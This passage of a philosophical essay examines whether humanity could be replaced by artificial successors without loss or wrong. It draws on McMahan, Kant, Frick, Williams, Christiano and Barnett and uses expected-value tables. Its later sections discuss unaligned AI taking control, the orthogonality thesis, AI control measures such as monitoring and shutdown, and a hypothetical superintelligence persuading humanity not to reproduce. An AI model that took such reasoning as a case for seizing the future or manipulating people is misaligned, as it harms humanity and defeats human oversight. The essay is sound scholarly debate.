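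McMahan defends persons against replacement partly by appeal to their interest in staying alive. He thinks the strength of this interest depends on how good their future would be and how closely they are connected to it by memory, character and plans. Most adults therefore have a much stronger interest in living than a newborn, and the reason to respect this interest is stronger than the reason to create someone new with an equally good life. This rules out replacing one person with one happier person, but perhaps not with a million happier people. So McMahan adds a moral constraint against killing people who have done nothing to make themselves liable to be killed. He thinks this constraint, though not absolute, is strong enough that replacing a person is never permissible in practice.

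Artificial successors could make the extreme cases more realistic, since killing everyone alive today might make room for millions of happy machines per victim. Most people would refuse to kill one person to create millions of others. McMahan's theory permits this refusal but doesn't specify at what number, if any, they should change their minds.

### From a person to a species

Even if no individual person is replaceable, humanity might be. Each generation ordinarily dies and another takes its place, and we don't think this wrongs anyone. On the accounts given so far, people are irreplaceable because of their desires, interests and rights, which only existing individuals have. A gentle replacement doesn't require anyone to die early. The humans who would otherwise have been born never exist, so they have no desires to thwart, and *Homo sapiens* as a species has no desires either.

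One of McMahan's objections to Singer is compatible with Shiller's view. Singer defends replaceability partly with the case of a woman who could conceive a healthier child if she waited three months. We think she should wait, even though she would then have a different child. McMahan replies that she will have one child either way. Creating someone who will live to 80 instead of someone else who would live only to 60 might be as good as giving a 60-year-old another 20 years. But few of us think that creating someone who will live to 60 is as important as saving a 20-year-old who would then live to 80, although both would add 60 years of life. The woman's case therefore doesn't show that creating one being makes up for killing another. It does suggest that we should prefer the happier of two possible beings, and a gentle replacement is a choice between possible beings.

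The inference from person to species can also fail in the other direction, because a whole can be irreplaceable even if its parts are not. Finneron-Burns observes that people often speak of humanity as though it were a corporate body, independent of the individuals who make it up. A football club, for example, survives the departure of every player, but its supporters would not accept a better club in its place. If humanity has this kind of value, replacing it could be a loss even if it wronged nobody.

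### Price and dignity

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant wrote that everything has either a price or a dignity. We can replace a thing that has a price with an equivalent, but a thing that has dignity has no equivalent. He thought that beings capable of morality have dignity, and that we must therefore never treat them merely as means.

Kant thinks we shouldn't treat a person's worth as an amount at all, even a very large one. If it were an amount, two people would be worth twice as much as one, and it might be right to give up one for the sake of two. His view forbids killing someone to make room for successors, however happy they would be, even if there would be a trillion of them.

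But Kant attributes dignity to all beings that can act morally, whatever their species. Regan criticises him for leaving out animals and those humans who cannot reason about right and wrong. An artificial mind that could act from duty would presumably have dignity too, so killing it for our sake would be as wrong as killing humans for its sake. And a rule about how to treat beings with dignity doesn't obviously require us to keep creating human ones. If the last humans died peacefully in the company of artificial moral agents, their deaths would not seem to violate anyone's dignity.

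### Keeping a valuable thing when a better one is available

Suppose a town could replace its old church with a more beautiful one on the same site. Many townspeople would refuse, even if they trusted the architect completely. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends this attitude, which he describes as a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable even when we could replace it with something of greater value.

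Cohen's main explanations are that the townspeople may value the church as a particular thing, not merely for its beauty, and also for its relation to them, if for example their parents were married there. He adds briefly that we must accept some things as given and not try to shape everything to suit ourselves. His complaint about utilitarianism is close to Regan's, but he applies it to things as well as living beings. Part of cherishing a thing is being disposed to regret its loss, but if only the amount of value matters, we never have reason to regret the destruction of a valuable thing as such, as long as something equally good replaces it.

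*Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of the book that includes Cohen's paper, calls his bias "non-absolute". The townspeople might give up their church if they needed the site for a hospital. Cohen's argument therefore gives us a reason to keep what we have, but unlike Kant's, that reason could be outweighed by a large enough gain.

Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* cites Cohen and Frick for the view that it is appropriate to value humanity itself in this way. How well the view works depends on why we should preserve valuable things, and philosophers disagree about this.

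One suggestion in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) is that a consequentialist can count a thing's history as part of its value. The new church might be more beautiful but less valuable overall, because nothing has happened there yet. Humanity has a long history, but artificial successors that we had made and taught would have a place in that history, much as a new wing belongs to an old house. They might therefore have some historical value from the start.

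Another explanation is attachment. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, argues that we become attached to things that are part of our lives and that severing these attachments is painful. He thinks this gives us a reason to keep a thing even if its replacement would be somewhat more valuable. Nearly everyone is attached to other humans. But over several generations, people might become just as attached to the machines they grew up with, and once no humans were left, nobody would feel the pain of separation.

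Nebel (2022), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, finds problems with Cohen's account and prefers to base the reason to preserve a thing on concern for that thing's own good. On this account, we shouldn't exchange one dog for a slightly happier dog, because we should care how things go for the dog we have. This seems right about dogs and people, but a church has no good of its own, and it is doubtful that a species has any beyond that of its members. If Nebel is right, the best version of Cohen's idea would protect every living human but give us little reason to ensure that there are humans in a thousand years.

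### The final value of humanity

*On the survival of humanity* (2017), by Johann Frick, is more directly about the species. Frick compares two reasons for ensuring that humanity survives. One is that there would be more happy lives. The other is that humanity has final value, and trying to sustain it is the appropriate response to this value. Someone who values blue whales in this way wants the species to continue, but need not want as many whales as the oceans can hold. Likewise, someone who agrees with Narveson that creating happy people makes the world no better can still think the end of humanity would be a loss.

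Frick also discusses John Broome's objection to the idea that adding happy people is neutral. Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy because it can cancel out things that are plainly bad. Suppose that a world with extra happy beings can't be ranked against a world without them, and that someone kills every human and creates a trillion happy machines. The killing is terrible, but because the machines make the two worlds hard to rank, it may no longer be possible to say that the result is worse than if nothing had happened. So someone who opposes replacement because new lives don't count in its favour may still be unable to say that it makes the world worse.

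If humanity has final value, replacing it would be a loss, though perhaps one worth accepting for a much better future. But, as Shiller concedes, replacement need not be complete. Suppose 100 million people kept 1% of the available land and energy and gave the rest to artificial minds. If welfare is proportional to resources, the artificial minds would lose about 1% of the welfare they could have had. So to justify keeping these people, humanity's final value would only need to outweigh that 1%.

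Strict believers in the total view would want that hundredth to go to machines too, since 1% of 10¹⁷ lives is a million billion. But anyone who gives humanity's survival much weight of its own has good reason to set something aside for it. Frick's argument is therefore a better objection to complete replacement than to giving most of the future to machines.

### The charge of speciesism

Critics of speciesism, such as Singer, compare it with racism and sexism. In *The Human Prejudice*, Williams replies that they misunderstand what it means to favour humans. Humans are more important to us, he argues, and putting them first doesn't require believing that they are more important from the point of view of the universe. He thinks the universe has no point of view, so we are neither important nor unimportant to it.

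If we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we try to rescue them without first asking how rational or self-aware they are. "They're human" seems to be reason enough. Critics answer that a racist might say "he's white" in the same way. Williams thinks the cases differ because racists and sexists, when they had to justify themselves, usually appealed to something else, such as supposed differences in intelligence, and what they said was false and self-serving. We don't usually need a further reason of this kind when we say that someone is human. He admits that this doesn't prove our preference for humans isn't a prejudice.

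Williams then asks why self-awareness or rationality should matter more than being human. One answer is that we care about them, but we care about being human too. Another is that it is simply better for the universe to contain rational beings, which he regards as a remnant of the belief that the universe is on our side.

In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) defends Williams against the philosopher Julian Savulescu. Savulescu thinks we can have a reason to relieve pain because pain is bad, even if we don't disapprove of it, and that we can think so without believing in a cosmic order. He regards species membership as arbitrary because it depends on chromosomes or the ability to interbreed. He imagines discovering that half of humanity is made of silicon instead of carbon. He thinks this would hardly change how we felt about our friends, and concludes that species membership can't be what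 matters to us.

Savulescu seems right about pain. Even if pain matters only from some creature's point of view, that creature need not be human. But Grau has a good reply about the silicon people. He says that our everyday idea of being human is older than genetics, and that the silicon people would still count as human in this sense.

Grau's reply also makes Williams's view less useful to opponents of replacement. If our silicon neighbours would be human in the sense that matters, artificial successors who had grown up among us and shared our way of life might be too. Loyalty to humanity could then include loyalty to them. Grau says only that being human can matter morally. He doesn't try to say how much, and he allows that a being of another kind could have a moral status equal to or higher than ours.

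### Williams's benevolent aliens

Williams ends his essay by imagining that kind, reasonable aliens come to Earth. They are much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much attachment to one's own species or culture leads to conflict, so they propose to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our customs. Some humans want to collaborate and others resist. Williams compares the resisters to a people, such as the Basques, defending its identity against a larger group that wants to absorb it. He thinks loyalty to one's species is an ethical idea of the same kind, and that it is open to dispute like other group loyalties.

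He then supposes that the aliens come to believe things will never go well here until they remove us. People who think only impartial principles count might have to agree, and they couldn't be sure that any reluctance they felt wasn't just another prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left would be "Which side are you on?"

Williams's question is rousing, but a leader on either side of a race war could ask it too. We also don't need species loyalty to explain why the aliens shouldn't kill us. Regan and McMahan would object to the killing because of what it would do to each victim, and they would object just as much if the aliens killed some of their own kind to make room for happier ones.

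The earlier proposal, in which nobody dies, is a better test of species loyalty. Many of us would object if kind and competent strangers abolished our customs, even if we ended up more peaceful. Savulescu's reply is weak here because, according to Grau, he mainly discusses aliens who want to destroy us and seems to see nothing troubling in the milder scheme.

Williams also attacks the ideal observer, an imaginary figure who feels everyone's suffering equally and whom utilitarians use to correct our biases. He thinks feeling all that suffering would be such a nightmare that anyone guided by it would want to annihilate the planet. Singer replies that the observer would also feel all the world's happiness, and that only an extreme pessimist would expect it to choose annihilation. Grau doubts that the happiness would much comfort anyone in such torment.

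Singer has the stronger argument here. How much suffering an observer could bear to feel is a poor guide to what would be best. Surgeons who felt every cut they made couldn't operate, but this doesn't show that surgery does more harm than good.

### Three exchanges

People may prefer humans to artificial successors because they think that human lives are worth more, that we are entitled to favour our own kind, or that each of us has claims that no successor can inherit. We can test these reasons by imagining that future humans are replaced by an equal number of conscious successors whose lives are exactly as good as the humans' lives would have been, 5% better, or a thousand times better.

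| Reason for preferring humans | Equally good lives | 5% better | A thousand times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each human life counts double | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |
| We may favour our own kind | May refuse | May refuse | Unclear |
| People alive today have claims, and nobody dies early | No objection | No objection | No objection |
| People alive today have claims, and the exchange involves killing them | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden, unless the constraint can give way |

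The weakest defence of the view that humans cannot be replaced without loss is that human lives are worth more. Even if a human life counts double, a successor's life that is more than twice as good will still outweigh it. It is also unclear why human lives should count for more. If the reason is that we can think and love, successors who did these things better would presumably count for even more than we do. However, a worth that humans had because God made them in his image might not depend on abilities.

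People alive today have firmer claims. If you owe a friend money, you can't settle the debt by giving a larger sum to a stranger, and we can't make it up to people we have killed by creating happier beings. For Kant and Regan, this is true however great the gain. But these claims belong to particular people and end with them. They would fully protect the last human until she died of old age, but they don't imply that anyone should exist after her.

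Partiality is the most plausible reason to refuse a gentle replacement. A father can choose to read to his own daughter without believing that she is worth more than the girl next door, even if the other girl might enjoy the story more. Similarly, people can want their descendants to be human while admitting that a world of machines would be just as good from an impartial point of view. They can therefore accept the second premise as a claim about how good outcomes are and still have a reason to refuse replacement.

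Partiality is usually wrong when it harms someone else. A father who gives his daughter a job she isn't fit for wrongs the better candidates, and pigs in factory farms suffer greatly because of our preference for our own species. But if we keep having human children and never build artificial successors, no successor will exist to be harmed. The charge of speciesism is therefore weaker here than when Singer makes it on behalf of animals. It would become much stronger if there were artificial minds whose interests counted and we neglected them.

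Shiller could answer that an act can be wrong without a victim, as with burning coal. But people who burn coal gain only wealth, whereas people who refuse replacement are trying to keep families and ways of life that matter a great deal to them. This seems reason enough to refuse, even if the successors' lives would be 5% better.

Lives a thousand times better than ours are hard to imagine, and it is less clear that our attachments could justify refusing them. The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons for prolonging our species will be partial ones, arising from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects impartial reasons eventually to favour hastening human extinction, so our descendants may face a tragic conflict between the two kinds of reason. Keeping a small human population would ease the conflict, but our descendants would still have to decide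 who belonged to it, and most families would die out.

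## Whether artificial successors would have lives that matter

So far we have assumed that successors would be conscious and live well. The third premise of the argument for replacement depends on whether they could.

To make up for the loss of humanity's future, successors would have to meet four conditions. They must be conscious or have moral status for some other reason, their lives must go well for them, they must value things worth valuing, and they must last. The last condition matters because a flourishing civilisation that collapsed after fifty years would not make up for a billion lost years of human life.

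Few people would require all four. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad, would be satisfied with successors who spent their lives blissfully making paperclips. Someone who thinks a good life consists in getting what one wants might not even require the paperclip makers to be conscious. But anyone who thinks knowledge and friendship are good in themselves would consider this civilisation a poor replacement for ours.

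| What someone thinks matters | Must successors be conscious? | Must their lives go well? | Must they value worthwhile things? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure and freedom from pain | Yes | Yes | Only if it makes them happier |
| Getting what one wants | Disputed | Yes | No |
| Knowledge, friendship and achievement | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Finishing the projects humanity began | Probably, if they must care about the goal | No | Yes |
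| The survival of moral agents | Disputed | No | Yes |

How long successors would need to last also depends on why their existence matters. On the total view, every extra happy century adds value, but if they matter because they would continue our science, they would need to last only until they finished it.

### Successors as a last resort

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, propose artificial successors as a fallback. They think we should build robots to carry on what is best in humanity if climate change or incurable viruses were slowly making the Earth uninhabitable for us. Unlike Shiller, they don't want machines to replace people who could have survived.

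Lavazza and Vilaça imagine robots that study particular people and reproduce their voices, knowledge, tastes and affections. They base this idea on Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2021), in which the mother of a gravely ill girl wants a robot to learn her daughter's ways well enough to take the girl's place. The robots would take in a person's memories as stories, images and sounds, so nobody would have to upload a mind. Other robots would not copy anyone in particular.

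We probably couldn't build billions of these robots, so somebody would have to decide whom to copy, including whether to leave out criminals and whether to prefer the young or old people who have experienced more. Lavazza and Vilaça doubt that people could agree in time, and suggest leaving the choice to a machine-learning algorithm. They admit that its data and designers could be biased, but think we might vote to rely on it anyway. This seems unlikely to resolve the disagreement, because someone would still have to tell the algorithm what a flourishing society is, and people who can't agree on whom to copy probably won't agree on that either.

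Lavazza and Vilaça think the robots would probably not be conscious, at least not as we are. They argue that part of the value of our world would survive, even though they regard sentient beings as the main source of value in the universe. The robots could extend our knowledge and treat one another well. They might even restart life from its chemical components, or speed up evolution until creatures like us appeared again.

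If the robots might one day bring us back, they would be valuable in the way a seed bank is. But a seed bank is worth little if nothing will ever grow again, and Lavazza and Vilaça imagine an Earth that has become uninhabitable for creatures like us. The robots might have to wait a very long time before we could live there again, and they would still have to want to bring us back.

### Erler's reply

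Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, worries that Lavazza and Vilaça accept extinction too quickly. Erler suggests that the effort of preparing successors might be better spent on keeping humans alive, partly by making AI safer. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of successors might hold off a hostile superintelligence. Erler points out that if friendly machines could do that, they could presumably have saved the humans too.

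In their answer, Lavazza and Vilaça deny that they accept extinction quickly. They say we can try to prevent it while also preparing successors as insurance in case prevention fails. Erler himself allows that it might be irresponsible to make no plans for the worst case. The two efforts are compatible in principle, but they would compete for engineers and computing power. Unlike ordinary insurance, this kind would not benefit the people who took it out, so it is worth having only if the successors' existence would be valuable without us.

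Erler doubts that artificial successors would have lives that matter if they weren't conscious, but he first considers how someone might argue that they would. On one popular theory, a person survives as long as the right chain of memories, beliefs and desires connects them to their past. If a machine could have these without feeling anything, we might all survive as unconscious machines after humanity went extinct. Surviving this way might even benefit us if knowledge and achievement are good for a person without anyone experiencing them.

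He finds this hard to believe, and asks how many of us would want extra years of life in a state like sleepwalking. You might become a brilliant pianist or finish an ambitious novel, but you would be aware of none of it, and no conscious being would read the novel. Most of us would see little point in those years. A world of unconscious programs, each advancing chess or science, seems pointless for the same reason, much like Knutzen's pattern of lights that nobody sees.

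Erler concludes that the proposal would be much more attractive if the successors were conscious. Lavazza and Vilaça reply that even unconscious successors could preserve our heritage and work towards new conscious life. This reply concedes much to Erler. If unconscious successors matter mainly because they might bring consciousness back, a world in which they never did would be nearly as great a loss as an empty one. Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest building successors partly from brain organoids, small models of the brain grown in a laboratory.

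### Whether a machine could be conscious

Suppose surgeons replaced your neurons one at a time with silicon chips that did exactly the same work. You would talk and behave as before, and it would be strange if your experiences faded without your ever mentioning it. People who find this persuasive conclude that consciousness depends on how a brain processes information, not on what it is made of. Lavazza and Vilaça reply that such a replacement may be technically impossible, even if we can conceive of it. The thought experiment also shows only that a very faithful copy of a brain would be conscious, and successors might work quite differently.

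Matthew Barnett argues in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that sufficiently sophisticated machines may well be conscious. Many people believe that octopuses are conscious, yet the last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in such different brains, he reasons, it is unlikely to be rare. He adds that most theories of consciousness refer to ways of handling information that machines could share.

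The octopus is good evidence that consciousness doesn't require a human-like brain. It is weaker evidence about machines, because octopuses and humans are both animals with neurons and bodies to keep alive, and any of these traits might be necessary for consciousness. Intelligence may also exist without consciousness. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that consciousness helps us focus our attention and notice what matters, and that a machine might do these things without it.

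One proposed test for consciousness is to ask a machine whether it thinks of itself as something more than its physical parts, and how it understands ideas such as reincarnation or swapping bodies. But Lavazza and Vilaça note that advanced language models could easily pass unless their training prevented it. These models can talk about the afterlife because they have learned from the writings of people who wondered about it. So we can't conclude much from whether today's systems claim or deny having inner lives.

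The third premise requires only that some future machine could be conscious. The argument about silicon neurons makes this fairly plausible, although some religious believers would say that a machine also needs a soul. A government deciding whether to hand the world to a particular set of machines would need to know much more.

### Whether their lives would go well

A conscious machine could be as miserable as a pig in a factory farm. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2024) argue that developers risk creating AI systems that threaten humanity or mistreating AI systems that deserve moral consideration, and that it would be extremely hard to avoid both at once.

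To keep a powerful AI safe, its makers may want to watch it constantly, restrict what it does, alter its desires and switch it off if necessary. We would think it terrible to treat a person this way. Designers could try to make an AI that enjoyed serving us, but a slave brought up to love slavery may still be wronged.

Successors that governed themselves would be free of our restrictions, but they might still suffer if suffering were useful to them. One reader of Barnett's essay suggests that clever machines would have little need for pain, since they could foresee damage without it, but that fear and stress might still help them achieve their goals. Shiller assumed that designers could leave such states out, which may be possible if the designers want to do so and know how.

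### Why intelligence does not guarantee good values

Many people assume that a mind much cleverer than ours would also be wiser, and so could be trusted with the future. Most researchers who worry about AI instead accept the orthogonality thesis, which is roughly that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The philosophers Müller and Cannon have challenged this thesis, arguing that a superintelligence would by definition be better than us at ethical reasoning, so it would surely realise that it shouldn't kill everyone to make paperclips.

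Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligence could think about ethics but denies that this would change its goals. Suppose an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips considers whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips would result from each. Switching would usually result in fewer, so it keeps its original goal.

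The AI could fully understand that killing humans causes suffering or breaks the Ten Commandments. Häggström imagines it reacting with "Yes, but so what". His closest human comparison is a heroin addict who robs his elderly mother to pay for the drug. The addict may know that this is wrong, and greater intelligence would only make him better at stealing.

This might be mistaken if there are objective moral truths, but Häggström shows that two further claims would also have to be true: that any sufficiently intelligent being could discover those truths, and that discovering them would compel it to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström is sceptical, but he admits that his argument is slightly circular, because it assumes that an AI can have the kind of fixed goal that the three claims together would rule out.

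Even if all three were true, humans might not be safe. If hedonism were the correct morality, a perfectly moral AI might kill us and turn our atoms into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom has suggested a compromise in which we would keep the Milky Way and give up the other hundred billion or so galaxies. Shiller was willing to allow a similar compromise on a smaller scale, in which a small human population would remain.

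### What a shared origin might preserve

Häggström's argument shows that an intelligent mind could have worthless goals, but not that the minds we build would have them. People often compare AIs to children, which suggests that AIs would grow up to care about much the same things as we do. Paul Christiano, who used to run OpenAI's language model alignment team (Filan 2021), thinks comparing them to companies would be just as accurate. An automated PepsiCo might spread across the universe maximising something like profit, and it is far from obvious that this would have any value.

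In a 2018 post that *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* later analysed, Christiano asked which AIs would be good successors even if they weren't trying to do what humans want. He counts an AI as a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an AI that does what we want. He thinks some would qualify. For example, if we reran evolution in a computer until a civilisation much like ours appeared, he thinks it would be strange to consider its future worthless because its planet was slightly smaller than ours.

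He was very unsure how much value other unaligned AIs would preserve. When he forced himself to guess, he said their flourishing might recover about a quarter of the value we would lose by failing to align AI, but that further thought might move this figure to zero or above 90%.

Christiano also warns that people who feel sorry for machines may conclude that we should be happy with whatever the machines decide to do. That doesn't follow, even if a machine can suffer and so deserves our compassion. A newborn baby deserves our care too, but that isn't a reason to put it in charge of a country. He fears that companies will make AIs that are very good at winning people's sympathy, and that anyone who doubts whether these AIs should inherit the universe will then look cruel.

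Barnett is more hopeful. Because AIs learn from human writing, he expects even unaligned ones to absorb many human ideas about what is valuable. He also thinks strange goals need not make a life worthless. A man's desire for a luxury watch is hardly nobler than a desire for paperclips, but satisfying it can still make him happy. Humans don't try to fill the universe with happiness either. They breed animals mainly to eat them, and many would rather leave wild habitats alone than reduce the suffering in them. Barnett concludes that, on the total view, aligning AI with human preferences may be roughly neutral, though it would clearly be good for people alive today.

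He is right that systems trained on our culture are unlikely to be as alien as a paperclip maker. But his argument is limited because, as he accepts, an AI could acquire our concepts without our preferences, much as a swindler understands trust without respecting it. Human writing also contains much cruelty and greed, so an AI could resemble us closely and still be a bad successor.

Christiano would prefer an AI that did what we wanted even if an unaligned one would probably turn out well, because we could then take our time and hand over control later if that still seemed right. When a reader made a similar point to Barnett, he replied that waiting isn't neutral, since everyone alive will die and be replaced by the next generation of humans anyway. That is true, but waiting keeps both a human future and an artificial one possible for longer. The next generation could still choose to build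 successors, whereas successors who had taken over might never bring humans back.

### Whether they would last

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, questions whether intelligence helps a species survive. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. The animals that survived mass extinctions tended to be small and able to eat many kinds of food, and there is no sign that more intelligent ones did better. Klotz thinks intelligence may be the only survival strategy that threatens the species that uses it, since the reasoning that produced modern physics also produced nuclear weapons. If so, even an AI with excellent values might destroy itself by changing its surroundings in ways it could not predict.

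His comparison is rather unfair to humans, a single species that still exists. Horseshoe crabs, like the sharks he also mentions, are a whole group of species, most of which may have died out long ago. Some of his evidence also doesn't apply to machines. Mammals with large brains face a higher risk of extinction partly because they have long pregnancies and small litters, whereas a machine could copy itself in minutes. His point about weapons does apply, since successors could fight wars too.

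### Putting numbers on the four conditions

The worked example below illustrates how much depends on each condition. It assigns a value of 100 to a long future that meets all four and zero to any other future. Humanity has to meet the conditions too. We are certainly conscious, but we might live badly, come to care about worthless things or die out. The probabilities are invented, and readers can substitute their own.

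| Condition | Artificial successors | Surviving humanity |
|---|---|---|
| They are conscious | 50% | 100% |
| Their lives go well | 80% | 80% |
| They value worthwhile things | 50% | 75% |
| They last | 50% | 50% |
| All four | 10% | 30% |

If the conditions are independent, we multiply their probabilities, which gives the successors' future a score of 10 and humanity's a score of 30. By Christiano's standard, good successors would need a score of at least 27, which is 90% of humanity's. A cautious person who uses Buchak's method and squares the probabilities would get scores of 1 and 9, which makes humanity nine times as good a bet instead of three times.

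A different theory of value changes the result as much as different probabilities would. A hedonist can ignore the third condition, so the successors' future is worth 20 and humanity's is worth 40. Someone who cares only about whether beings get what they want, and doesn't think they need to be conscious, can also ignore the first condition, so both futures are worth 40. On this view, the case for replacement already succeeds as far as value is concerned, though that alone would not make the exchange acceptable.

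The successors' four conditions are probably not independent. Suppose their makers are equally likely to understand minds well or badly. The four probabilities are 90%, 95%, 90% and 80% if they understand minds well, and 10%, 65%, 10% and 20% if they understand them badly. The averages are the same as in the table, but the chance of meeting all four conditions is about 62% in the first case and almost zero in the second, so the successors' future is now worth about 31. Humanity's conditions may be connected too, since a wise society is more likely to live well and to last. If its probabilities after the first are 95%, 95% and 80% in a wise world and 65%, 55% and 20% in a foolish one, its future is worth about 40, which is still more than the successors' but no longer three times as much.

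Connections can also lower the successors' score. If Bradley and Saad are right, the methods that give an AI good values may be the ones that make its life go badly. In the table, 80% of successors' futures go well and 50% involve good values, so at least 30% must do both. If only 30% did, the score would fall from 10 to 7.5.

Suppose next that the successors' lives could be a thousand times better than ours. With the probabilities in the table, their future would be worth 10,000. It would match humanity's even if their chance of meeting all four conditions were only 0.03%. Anyone who accepts this must be willing to give up a fairly good human future for one that would almost certainly be worthless. This seems reckless, particularly as we cannot tell a chance of 0.03% from one a hundred times smaller.

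Finally, a future might be worse than nothing. Suppose a long, miserable future is worth −100. The successors have a 5% chance of being conscious, living badly and lasting, so they lose 5 points. Humanity is certain to be conscious, which raises its chance of such a future to 10%, so it loses 10. The successors' score falls to 5 and humanity's to 20. But machines could be copied in vast numbers, and we don't know how intensely they could suffer. If a miserable future for them were worth −1,000, their score would be −40.

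| Assumption | Successors | Humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Independent conditions | 10 | 30 |
| Conditions that tend to hold together | 31 | 40 |
| Good successor lives a thousand times better | 10,000 | 30 |
| Misery as bad as a good future is good | 5 | 20 |
| Misery ten times worse for successors only | −40 | 20 |

The successors might not be conscious, which lowers the expected value of a good future for them but also lowers the expected harm of a terrible one. If a miserable future were more than four times as bad as a good one is good, for humans and machines alike, the successors' future would have a higher expected value than humanity's. But both values would be negative, so anyone who believed this should prefer that humanity had no successors at all.

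## How a replacement comes about, and whether that can make it wrong

The fourth premise of the argument for replacement says that humanity could give way to artificial successors without anyone doing serious wrong. Whether that is true depends on how the successors come to replace us, even if the world they make is no worse than ours. Similarly, a museum can acquire a painting by robbing its owner, by persuading her that it is a worthless copy, or by inheriting it from her. The museum ends up with the same painting in each case, but the owner has no complaint only if she chose to leave it to the museum.

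### Four routes to the same world

Suppose that in the year 2500 there are no humans, and ten billion conscious artificial minds live good lives. Four different histories could have led to this.

In the first case, machines kill everyone. In the second, nobody dies early, but a government or an AI stops people from having children, by force or by secretly making them sterile. In the third, everyone freely decides to have no children, and the last people die about 120 years later. In the fourth, each generation alters its children a little and approves of the result, until their descendants are entirely artificial.

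On the total view, these histories are almost equally good, because whatever people suffer on the way is tiny compared with the welfare of a very long future. Yet almost everyone would prefer some of these histories to others. If we rank them differently, it must be because of what happens to people along the way and what they do to one another.

In a 2017 paper, Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why causing human extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause living people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She tests these reasons against contractualism, which counts only objections that a person could make on their own behalf.

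The first reason fails this test because people who never exist have no point of view from which to object. The second fails because it rests on the value of civilisation itself, not on anyone's interests. A composer could object that she will have no audience, but that is a complaint about her own life. The only reasons left are the pain, the deaths and the trauma. Finneron-Burns concludes that if extinction had "no involuntary negative impacts on current people's interests", it would not be wrong.

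| Route | What living people could object to | How long they could turn back |
|---|---|---|
| Machines kill everyone | Losing the rest of their lives | Not at all |
| Force or deceit prevents births | Losing the chance to have children | Until the youngest are too old, if they find out and can resist |
| Everyone freely has no children | Perhaps nothing | About 45 years, while the youngest can still have children |
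| The human line changes by degrees | Pressure to keep up with the altered | Perhaps many generations, with growing difficulty |

Under contractualism, the first route is wrong even if everyone dies painlessly in their sleep, because each victim loses decades of life. The ancient philosopher Epicurus would have disagreed, because he thought death cannot harm the person who dies. If he was right, someone with an equivalence view might find nothing bad in an instant extinction that nobody foresaw. But if his argument worked, painlessly murdering a hermit would be excusable too, which seems a good reason to reject the argument.

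The second route is wrong too, even if nobody ever discovers the deceit. Contractualists judge a principle by whether people could reasonably reject it, and people can reasonably reject one that lets someone else secretly decide whether they will be parents.

Kaczmarek and Beard object that nothing in contractualism itself stops possible people from having a claim to exist. This may be right, but it makes only a limited difference to the third route. Contractualists usually compare objections one at a time instead of adding them up. They would therefore weigh a possible child's claim against the reasons of the particular couple who don't want a child, and those reasons will often be strong. The comparison would have the same result for every couple, however many there were.

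So contractualism permits a gentle replacement but doesn't recommend one, because artificial minds that we never build, like people who are never born, have no objection to make. It also covers only whether extinction would be wrong, so someone can accept Finneron-Burns's argument and still think that a freely chosen and painless extinction would be a terrible pity.

### How free the free choice would be

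In the third route, everyone makes the same choice, but humanity could die out even if some people chose differently. Estimates of the smallest human population that could sustain itself range from about 150 to 40,000. Suppose the highest estimate is right. If 50,000 people out of 8 billion wanted children and could find one another, the species might survive. If only 5,000 did, it would eventually die out against their wishes, although nobody had forced them.

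Even one of the 50,000 might find her choice less free than it looks. If nearly everyone else had decided against children, any child she had would grow up with few playmates and grow old in a world with hardly any doctors. She might decide not to have a child for that reason alone. Her neighbours would not have wronged her by having no children, but it would be misleading to say she had freely chosen the end of humanity.

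Humanity could also die out without anyone choosing that outcome. If each generation had two-thirds as many members as the last, 8 billion people would dwindle to 40,000 in about 30 generations, or roughly 900 years. Every couple might have exactly the family they wanted without ever consenting to extinction. It would then be hard to say who acted wrongly, though people who saw the decline coming could reasonably expect their governments to make it easier to raise children.

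Torres imagines a superintelligence that convinces everyone of Benatar's view that having children is wrong. If it used good arguments and people made up their own minds, an equivalence theorist would have no objection. But a machine that could persuade 8 billion people to give up having children could probably also have persuaded them to have more. If it would have succeeded whichever side it took, our agreement would be no evidence that its arguments were good. This kind of persuasion seems closer to the second route than to the third.

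### The last generation

Benatar distinguishes dying-extinction, in which humanity ends because no new people are born, from killing-extinction, in which someone kills the people who already exist. He accepts only the first. The distinction is important, but it doesn't settle whether an extinction is wrong, since secretly sterilising everyone would also cause extinction without killing anybody.

Dying-extinction can involve much suffering. As the population aged, there would be fewer people to grow food, repair power stations and care for the sick. The last few might die alone. Benatar recognises this and suggests that it could justify creating some new people, so that humanity shrinks more gradually. He calls this phased extinction.

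His proposal requires many more births, and Benatar thinks being born harms everyone. Suppose each generation is half the size of the one before. After ten generations, the last one has about 8 million members instead of 8 billion, so about a thousandth as many people suffer the final hardships. But almost 8 billion more people have been born in the meantime. If we ignore the hardships of a shrinking population, phasing is therefore an improvement only if belonging to a last generation is worse than the whole harm of having been born. Someone who thinks most lives are good avoids this problem, but also has less reason to want extinction.

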